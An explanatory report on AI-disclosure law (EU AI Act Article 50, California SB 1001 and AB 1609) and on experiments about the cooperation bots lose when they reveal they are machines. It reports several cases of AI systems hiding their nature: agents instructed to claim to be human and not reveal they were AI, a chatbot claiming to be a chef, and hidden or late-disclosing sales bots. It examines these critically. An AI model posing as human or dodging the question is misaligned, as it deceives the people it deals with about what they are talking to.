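Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company that only uses the system is a deployer and has no duty under Article 50(1).

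Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a bank that builds its own chatbot is a provider. If it uses a vendor's chatbot without changing it, the vendor is the provider. If the bank retrains the vendor's system and puts it into service under its own name, the bank becomes the provider of the new version.

Under this arrangement, a bank that uses a vendor's bot without disclosing that it is a machine can gain the extra sales while the vendor risks the fine. The vendor has a reason to build an announcement that its clients cannot switch off, but it may lose clients to a less careful competitor. The Commission expects providers to keep people informed throughout the system's life, whoever is using it. The bank may also face EU consumer law, which forbids misleading people about the main characteristics of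 a product or service.

The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered the translations and described the guidelines as adopted. Regardless of the guidelines' adoption, the duty in Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August, even to systems already on the market.

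Article 50(1) covers conversations whether the machine or a person starts them. It doesn't cover an employee who uses AI to draft a reply and then checks and sends it herself. But a company can't escape the duty just because an employee could have stepped in.

The European Commission says that AI agents that book tables, negotiate contracts or make purchases must tell any person they deal with that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will deal with people, it should design the agent to disclose itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. A Duplex call to a restaurant in Paris would therefore need an announcement, even though the restaurant never chose to use Google's system. Conventus Law, commenting on the May draft, noted that the Act never uses the word "agent", so a court might not accept everything the Commission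 expects of agents.

### When a machine is obvious

A provider need not tell people that they are talking to a machine if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases where there is almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a character in a single-player video game in which no other human can take part.

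A help-desk chatbot does not qualify for the exception, because customers may think that a person wrote its replies. Most people now know that such chatbots exist, but this is not enough, because they may still not recognise one when they use it. The Commission also rules out the exception for systems that are open to the public and whose likely users include children, elderly people or others to whom it is less obvious that they are dealing with a machine.

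### When the announcement must come

Article 50(5) requires providers to inform people clearly, no later than the first interaction. For telephone calls, the Commission recommends a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone alone is not enough, nor is a vague word like "assistant" or a sentence in the terms and conditions. The freight bot that called itself "AI customer service" and then "the dispatcher" might not meet this standard.

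One announcement is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including financial advice, complaints and conversations with vulnerable people. The system must also disclose that it is a machine whenever someone asks or is clearly confused, so Meta's label would not have excused the chatbot that claimed to be a chef.

The timing rule forbids the delayed announcement that preserved more sales in the loan experiment. It also limits what researchers can learn from companies. The AI Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, so laboratories in the EU can still compare hidden and disclosed bots. The Commission gives the example of a study testing whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human. A lender that sold real loans with a hidden bot would not be exempt, because research would not be the system's only purpose. The most direct evidence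 on lost sales may now have to come from outside the EU, or from before August 2026.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, and a small provider with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. The smaller fine is less than the €199,250 that the firm in the earlier example gained by hiding its bot, so a single fine would not deter a small provider with that much to gain, even if it were certain to be caught.

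National market surveillance authorities enforce the rule in most cases. The EU's AI Office enforces it when the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Anyone who believes a provider has broken the rule can complain to an authority.

### One sales call under each law

Suppose a bank with annual revenue of $2 billion uses a bot to phone an existing customer and offer to renew her loan. The bot sounds human, describes the terms truthfully, and never mentions that it is a machine. The table compares the laws that might apply.

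| | California, SB 1001 | California, AB 1609 | EU, Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | July 2019 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Whoever uses the bot | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | The bot's provider |
| Ordinary phone calls | Apparently not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Intent to deceive | Necessary | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Time of disclosure | Not stated | Not stated | By the first interaction |
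| Right to a human | No | Yes, in business hours | No |

If the customer lives in California, SB 1001 does not help her, because the bank used an ordinary telephone line and told her nothing false about the loan. Moving the conversation to a chat window would remove only the first of these two obstacles for a prosecutor.

From January 2027, AB 1609 will require the bank to tell its customer that she is dealing with a bot, because a reasonable person would probably think it was human. She will also be able to ask for an employee. A bank with revenue of $400 million would have neither duty. It is less clear whether the law covers people who have never been customers, because it identifies Californian customers by their account address and these people have no account. Its reference to prospective customers suggests that legislators meant to protect them too.

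AB 1609 does not specify when the bank must disclose the bot. The bank might wait until just before it asks the customer for a decision. A prosecutor could argue that the bot was already misleading the customer when it began to speak, and that a notice at the end is not a clear one. The prosecutor's reading seems more natural, but AB 410 would have settled the question by requiring disclosure in the first communication.

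If the customer lives in France, the bot has to say at the start that it is a machine. This duty applies whether or not the offer is true and whatever the bank's size, although the provider's size affects the maximum fine. Article 50(1) does not require the bank to provide a person if the customer asks for one, so any right to that would have to come from another law.

The EU's rule therefore exposes a firm to the full loss of sales from disclosure, because people hear the announcement before anything else. California's new law may allow an announcement that loses fewer sales, but it adds the expense of employees. Those employees could also recover some lost sales, since a customer who dislikes the machine can ask for a person instead of hanging up, but this depends on how long the customer has to wait. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in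 which 81 percent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. The law's target is 15 minutes, but only about 23 percent of all respondents would wait more than five.

### What legislators and critics said

Business groups opposed AB 1609 mainly over the right to reach a human. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, predicted that an earlier, stricter draft would impose "massive costs" that would raise prices and lower the quality of service. The trade group InternetWorks argued that companies might replace useful chatbots with static help pages to avoid providing staff, and that time limits would push employees to hurry customers. In the passages the committees quote, neither group objects to telling customers that a chatbot is a machine.

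Companies may expect to lose little by telling customers that they are dealing with a machine, at least when the customers contact them first. Microsoft even supported AB 410, which would have imposed a broader duty to disclose.

European critics have paid more attention to the announcement itself. *Always read the label*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, warns that repeated notices could frustrate customers and reduce the efficiency AI agents are meant to bring. The Commission accepts some of this and wants notices to suit the setting, partly because people stop noticing labels they see everywhere.

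Supporters of disclosure usually appeal to a right to know. Wilson argued that Californians deserve to know whether they are dealing with a person, and that a simple statement of fact would increase trust. The European Commission adds that people who know they are dealing with AI can decide how far to rely on what it tells them. The unions behind AB 1609 also wanted to protect customer-service jobs.

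The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) acknowledged that disclosure might reduce engagement, but argued that transparency builds trust and does not discourage people from dealing with AI. In the loan and freight trials, disclosure did discourage them. It may still protect trust over several years, because people would not later discover that a company had fooled them, but those trials were too short to show this.

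Two civil-liberties groups objected to AB 410. EFF argued that requiring disclosure from every bot, even harmless ones, served no significant public interest and violated the constitutional right to free speech. The committee considered both claims debatable, partly because a generative model's output is only loosely connected to what a human wanted to say. Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, preferred to keep the focus on deceptive bots. It worried about anonymous speech online and pointed out that whistleblowers might one day use bots to publish what they know.

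The Californian committees treated disclosure as a benefit to users, and none considered that it might also harm them. The costs they counted were court time, staffing and compliance.

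## Honest ways to reduce the cost

A firm that has to tell people they are dealing with a bot can still try to reduce the resulting loss of cooperation. It might change how the bot behaves, what the bot tells people, or what people gain by cooperating. Some changes would work only by keeping people from taking in the disclosure, such as having the bot mumble it.

An honest measure reduces the cooperation cost of disclosure while people still believe, when they decide, that their partner is a machine. Researchers can check this belief by asking people, right after they decide, what they thought their partner was. It is harder to check whether the cost fell, because a measure that increases cooperation with a disclosed bot may increase it just as much when the same bot is hidden, leaving the gap between the two unchanged.

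Suppose that letting bot A from the earlier invented example chat with people raises cooperation from 45 to 75 percent when they are told it is a machine.

| | Hidden | Disclosed | Disclosure cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Chat, if it helps the hidden bot less | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Chat, if it helps the hidden bot equally | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

Either way, an operator that discloses gains 30 points by adding the chat. But if the chat also adds 30 points when the bot is hidden, the operator has as much reason to hide it as before. Telling these cases apart requires four groups of people, one for each combination of label and chat. Most experiments on these measures include only some of these groups.

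### Talking before deciding

Crandall and colleagues created S# by adding messages to S++, the algorithm that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues later used. Before each round, both players could send messages from a fixed list. S# had a script for each of its strategies. When it offered steady cooperation, it sent a proposal and a threat to punish a partner who broke the agreement. It then sent praise if the partner complied and a complaint if they didn't. After punishing a partner, it sent a message of forgiveness.

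When its partner proposed a plan with a high enough payoff, S# chose among the strategies that fitted the plan. It gave less weight to proposals from partners who had not followed their own earlier ones. Its messages came from its actual plans, so it usually did what it said it would do, unlike many of the human players.

In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging messages doubled mutual cooperation for S#, as it did for human players, although S# sent more threats and hateful messages and less praise. Since the players did not know who their partners were, the study shows only that messages help an undisclosed bot cooperate with people.

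Anwar and Georgalos tested the effect of letting people talk with a partner they had been told was a machine. Between March and June 2026, 234 students at two British universities each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. One group played GPT-5.2 without chatting. Two other groups could chat with it freely, one for three minutes before each game and the other for two minutes before every round. A fourth group chatted with human partners before every round.

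| Partner and chat | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperation, opening rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 84% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 89% |
| Human, chat before every round | 76% | 83% |

One chat raised cooperation by 35 points, and further chats added almost nothing. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine in ten games, with or without a chat, so the difference came from the students. When cooperation broke down in games without a chat, the student had defected first in 99.6 percent of cases.

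Students learned from the chat how GPT-5.2 would respond to them. When GPT-5.2 stated a rule, it was nearly always to cooperate as long as its partner did. Suppose a student believes that GPT-5.2 will copy her last move, a rule known as tit-for-tat. If she defects once, she gains 7 points in that round. There is a 0.8 probability of another round, in which she cooperates again, GPT-5.2 defects, and she gets 0 points instead of 30. On average, she loses 0.8 × 30 − 7 = 17 points. If she keeps defecting, she loses 45. Even a selfish student who would feel no guilt about exploiting a machine should therefore cooperate if she believes the rule. The advice that failed in the 2019 experiment did not include such a rule.

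### What changed in the students' strategies

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which rules the students followed. They assumed that each student followed one of six rules, with occasional slips, and found the mix of rules that made the observed choices most likely.

| Estimated rule | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
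| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Two other conditional rules | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

The near disappearance of constant defection is the firmest result in the table. Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that students who chatted every round tended to reciprocate with a human but to cooperate unconditionally with GPT-5.2. This conclusion is much less certain. Until somebody defects, a student who always cooperates makes the same choices as one who follows tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Only 16 percent of rounds in the group that chatted with GPT-5.2 every round came after a defection, so the students had few chances to show which rule they followed. The difference in unconditional cooperation was also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

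According to the paper's summary, participants also kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. This seems to mostly describe GPT-5.2, because the paper's tables count both speakers' statements together, and the students made only about 23 of the 441 conditional promises in the group with one chat. The figures are still useful because they show that GPT-5.2 kept its promises to cooperate and punished less often than it threatened to.

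### The missing hidden version of GPT-5.2

Once they could chat, students cooperated slightly more with GPT-5.2 than with each other, by only 3 points in the last three games. That rules out a large machine penalty, but disclosure may still have reduced cooperation. GPT-5.2 almost never defected first, so it may resemble bot B in the earlier example, which did as well as a human when people knew it was a bot and better when they didn't.

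Cooperation with a hidden GPT-5.2 could not have exceeded 100 percent, so with chat, disclosure lowered cooperation by at most about 15 percentage points. The loss could still have been as large as the ten points in the 2019 experiment. Chat also raises cooperation between humans, by about 50 points in earlier experiments that Anwar and Georgalos review, so it would presumably have helped a hidden GPT-5.2 too.

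The students who chatted with GPT-5.2 were also at Lancaster, while those who played it in silence or chatted with humans were at Birmingham. A difference between the two universities is unlikely to explain a 35-point rise, but it could easily account for some of the smaller gap between human and AI partners.

Conversation is still the most promising measure for an operator that has already decided to disclose. It leaves people correctly informed, and it took only one exchange. Nobody knows whether it makes hiding that the partner is a machine less attractive.

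### Acting fairly

A disclosed bot can chat fluently and still do badly, as the earlier experiment with selfish, cooperative and fair agents showed. The published version, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, appeared in April 2026. The participants were Chinese students, who took part in spring 2024, and the agents ran on GPT-4. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either humans or one type of agent. Partners changed every round, so nobody could build a relationship or retaliate. Before choosing, each player sent two messages.

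The selfish agents had instructions to care only about their own payoff, and the cooperative ones to maximise both players' payoffs. The fair agents had instructions to value fairness but put themselves somewhat ahead of their partner. None had orders to cooperate or defect. In half of the sessions, the researchers truthfully told students whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". The preprint, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, gives these results for the labelled sessions:

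| Partner | Students' cooperation, compared with a human partner | Agreements the agent broke | Agreements the students broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | 45% |
| Fair agent | 3.8 points lower | 10% | 57% |
| Cooperative agent | 16.9 points lower | 0% | 68% |
| Selfish agent | 26.5 points lower | 72% | 79% |

Only the fair agents drew nearly as much cooperation as human partners, and the margin of error allows for a gap of up to 13 points. Students also broke their word to fair agents more often than to each other, evidently because they still felt less bound by a promise to a machine. Overall cooperation was nearly level partly because the fair agents were better at reaching agreements.

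The finding that only fair agents succeed is weaker than it looks, because the labelled sessions with fair agents took place in Xi'an and all the others in Kunming. Students in Xi'an may simply have been more cooperative. The Xi'an group also included more women, 68 percent compared with 48 percent among students with human partners.

### Whether a bot has to break promises

A company could hardly release a bot that breaks one agreement in ten, as the fair agents did, because customers would have good reason to complain. Students cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises, but this is a correlation across all three personas. Since the cooperative agents never broke a promise and the selfish ones usually did, the correlation largely reflects the difference between the personas.

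Broken promises also gave students no selfish reason to cooperate. Mutual cooperation paid each player 70 points and mutual defection 40, while a lone defector got 80 and the other player 10. Defecting therefore gained a student 10 points if the agent cooperated and 30 if it defected. A student who broke an agreement gained 10 points against an agent that always kept its word and, on average, about 12 against one that broke a tenth of its agreements. If the fair agents' conduct did raise cooperation, the reason must have been something like respect or a sense of fairness.

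The researchers suggest that people respond to a partner who is willing to cooperate but ready to stop when others don't reciprocate. A bot can show this readiness without breaking a promise if its promises are conditional. GPT-5.2, for example, told students that it would cooperate as long as they did. This works only when people meet the same bot again, because in a single encounter the bot has to choose before it knows what the other player has done.

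The fair agents also raise a question of honesty unrelated to promises, because their instructions described them as human and told them not to reveal that they were AI. The researchers told students in the labelled sessions the truth, but an agent following these instructions would have dodged a direct question. The European Commission expects a system to say that it is a machine whenever someone asks, so a firm would have to remove the instruction not to reveal it. The experiment does not show whether the agents would have done as well without that instruction.

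### A near-test of the fair agents' disclosure cost

In the other half of the sessions, the researchers told students only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans". Both sets of sessions took place in Xi'an, and they allow a rough comparison of the same fair agent with and without a label. With the label, students and agents agreed to cooperate in 87.5 percent of rounds and students kept 43 percent of those agreements, so students cooperated after an agreement in about 38 percent of all rounds. Without the label, they did so in 34 percent.

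Students may also have cooperated in some rounds without an agreement. If they never did so when the agent was labelled and always did so when it was unlabelled, total cooperation would have been 38 percent with the label and 42 percent without it. Labelling the fair agent therefore reduced cooperation by at most about 4 points, before allowing for chance, and may not have reduced it at all.

That result understates the cost because the unlabelled agents weren't really hidden. Students knew that they might be dealing with a machine, and on average they judged correctly that they were. The experiment also doesn't show that fairness lowered the cost, since the sessions with cooperative and selfish agents took place in different cities with and without the label.

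### Rewards and punishments

Another approach is to change what people gain by cooperating, rather than changing the bot. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, put nearly 2,000 people into groups of four for 20 rounds of a public goods game. All the players were human, but the researchers told players in some groups that their three partners were machines, and measured how much less those groups contributed.

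| What players could do between rounds | Shortfall when partners were "machines", in tokens (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each player gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also reward other players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also punish other players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also reward and punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions about as much when the bot was disclosed as when it was hidden, so the gap remained. Only combining the two closed it.

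The researchers offer what they call an exploratory explanation. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if to find out how little would still earn a reward. They did not do this with supposed humans. The pattern also disappeared when the supposed machines could punish, although players used fewer than one in twenty of their chances to do so. This fits the idea that people exploit machines partly because they expect them to be lenient.

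Compared with having only one of the two tools, having both raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 tokens and lowered contributions to supposed humans by 1.0. More than a third of the reduction in the gap may therefore have come from lower contributions to supposed humans. That fall was not statistically significant, but without it the gap would have shrunk by only 1.8 tokens. Given the intervals, it is also somewhat uncertain whether the combination closes the gap more than punishment alone does, since a difference as large as the one observed could fairly easily arise by chance.

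Rewarding and punishing people doesn't mislead them, so this measure would pass the test of belief. A booking service could reward customers who keep their appointments and charge those who don't turn up, and say openly that a bot handles both. But the players who rewarded and punished in the experiment were human, and people might react differently to a fine from a real machine.

### Telling people what others think

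People may also cooperate more with machines if they learn that others approve of it. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies that tested this with 7,917 people. Some participants could share money with a beneficiary, others could punish those who did not share, and others decided how far to trust the people who had shared or punished. The screen labelled each player as an online worker or a bot.

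People who shared with a bot gained trust from others, but less than people who shared with a human. Participants were also less likely to punish someone for not sharing with a bot. *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* (Dolan, 2023) reports that the gains in trust generally rose when the researchers told participants of a strong consensus in favour of sharing. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers, told Dolan that making people aware of changing norms is better than giving bots a human appearance.

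In the fair-agent experiment, students' guesses about how often others cooperated were the best predictor of their own cooperation, which also suggests that norms matter. But cooperative people may simply expect others to be like them, so the 2023 studies, which gave people information about how often others cooperated, are better evidence.

These studies are still indirect evidence about disclosure. They mainly measured the reputation people earn by treating bots well, and reputation gives a customer on a private call with a sales bot little reason to change her behaviour. A firm can honestly tell customers that most people are happy to deal with its bot only if that is true, and a firm that says so without having asked people risks replacing one false belief with another.

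### Giving a reason for using AI

A firm could also explain why a machine is calling. Grabe and Lübke registered a trial comparing an opening that includes such a reason with a shorter one. The main outcome is whether the customer books an appointment. The researchers also planned to record how long calls lasted and how many customers asked for a human or hung up within a minute.

The registry entry lists no results and describes the random assignment in two ways. According to one passage, the firm assigned each customer by a digital coin flip. According to another, all customers due for a call on a given day went into the same group. Assigning customers individually would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, with 4,000 customers in each group and half of them booking. If the firm assigned whole days, the trial compares only about 13 days with 13 others, and a busy Monday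 could distort the result.

The trial could be useful even if the shorter opening does not mention AI. It would then compare an undisclosed bot with one that discloses and explains itself, which is the choice many firms face. If bookings were equal, those firms would have little reason not to disclose. The trial has no results yet, and the best evidence so far on explanations is discouraging. The 2019 advice failed, and Ozkes and colleagues found that explaining an algorithm did not change how people bargained with it.

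### Whether humanlike cues make people forget

Humanlike cues are the most disputed measure. Makovi and colleagues (2025) write that giving robots eyes, emotional displays or humanoid bodies has not worked very well, and that feminine or masculine features may reinforce prejudice. A humanlike voice may work better. In the freight trial, the dispatch bot got fewer responses when it disclosed that it was a machine, but adding interjections and filler words halved that loss.

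The case against such cues is that they may work by making people forget that the caller is an AI, which would make the cues dishonest whenever they succeed. Suppose a driver learns in the first seconds of a call that the caller is an AI. Then it says "that, uh", as a person does when searching for a word, and by the time he answers he is talking to it as he would to a human dispatcher. He then makes his decision under a false belief about the caller, even though he was told the truth.

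People can respond socially to something they know is a machine. Anwar and Georgalos cite older research by Nass and Moon in which people applied norms such as reciprocity even to simple computers. A natural voice may also be easier to listen to. A driver can enjoy the call more without forgetting that the voice is a machine's, just as a reader can be moved by a character she knows is invented.

The freight figures give the reply some support. Humanlike cues raised interest in the load by about 14 points whether or not the bot was disclosed. Forgetting can't explain the increase among drivers who were never told about the bot, and whatever does explain it could also have produced the increase among drivers who were told.

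Disclosure raised the share of drivers who did not respond from 15 to 26 percent with the plain voice and from 8 to about 13 percent with the humanlike one, a relative increase of 60 to 75 percent in both cases. The humanlike cues seem to have kept more drivers on the line generally, without making the announcement matter less to them. This is so even though the cues raised the response rate by 13 points for the disclosed bot and only 7 for the hidden one.

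This argument is suggestive, but nobody asked the drivers whether they thought a person or a machine was calling. The platform could have found out whether that mattered by having the bot repeat that it was an AI just before asking if the driver wanted the load. If interest had stayed at 50 percent rather than falling back to 36 percent, that would have shown that the cues worked even when drivers knew they were talking to a machine. Until someone runs that trial, a firm that uses humanlike cues should at least add the reminder.

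### Naming the person who benefits

How people treat a machine caller usually affects someone, but people who hear that the caller is a machine may conclude that it affects nobody. Telling them who benefits would correct the mistake. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023), 1,198 people played online with machines. They were considerably more generous, and more inclined to return favours, when they knew that a person received the machine's earnings than when they knew that nobody did. When they had no information about the earnings, they showed only weak concern for the machine.

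Many experiments were vague about what happened to the machine's earnings. The researchers reviewed more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines and found that the studies differed greatly in what happened to this money and in what participants knew about it. Some of the measured drop in cooperation after disclosure may occur because participants are left to assume that no one receives the money.

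The bargaining experiments are less encouraging. Having a human beneficiary made students in Osaka accept more low offers, but it did not clearly raise the offers they made. It also hardly helped the supposed AI players in the three-player game.

Naming the beneficiary is honest as long as the statement is accurate and not exaggerated. A bot that books tables for a particular person can truthfully say so, and the European Commission expects agents to disclose whom they act for. A lender's bot is a harder case, because customers told that a sale helps "the team" might imagine somebody earning a commission when the money goes to shareholders.

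### Telling people late

In the loan trial, customers bought more often when the bot disclosed that it was a machine after the conversation rather than before. Disclosure after the purchase plainly fails the test, because the customer was wrong about the caller when she decided. Disclosure between the pitch and the decision seems to pass, because she knows the truth before she decides.

Late disclosure is not an honest measure, even apart from the European rule that forbids it. It would be honest only if buying were the customer's only decision that counted, but during the pitch she also decides to stay on the line and answer questions about her finances while believing the bot is a person.

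### Which measures faced a hidden version of the same bot

Very few experiments have compared a measure's effect on a disclosed bot with the results of the same bot when hidden.

| Measure | Comparison with a hidden version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to treat the bot like a human | Yes | No detectable improvement |
| Humanlike cues | Yes | Smaller loss of responses; belief not checked |
| Disclosure after the pitch | Yes | More sales than early disclosure, but not honest |
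| Fair conduct | Partly: students knew the unlabelled agent might be a machine | Cost of at most about 4 points |
| Rewards and punishments | Partly: both labels, but on human players | Gap closed |
| Naming the beneficiary | Partly: both labels, but on human players | Gap hardly smaller |
| Chat with GPT-5.2 | No | Large gain for the disclosed bot |
| Preset messages | No disclosed version | Large gain for the undisclosed bot |
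| Information about norms | No | More trust for people who shared |
| A reason for using AI | Unclear | No results listed |

Humanlike cues are the only possibly honest measure that has reduced the loss of cooperation for a real bot in a full comparison. Conversation produced the largest gains but has never been tested in a full comparison.

Testing whether chat reduces the drop in cooperation caused by disclosure can be expensive, because it can take thousands of participants. Suppose that people's cooperation rates in a repeated game have a standard deviation of 30 points, and that chat shrinks the drop from 10 points to 5. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each of four groups, or roughly 4,500 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change. Anwar and Georgalos had 234. If chat eliminated the drop entirely, about 1,100 people in total would be enough, which is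 fewer than took part in the fair-agent experiment.
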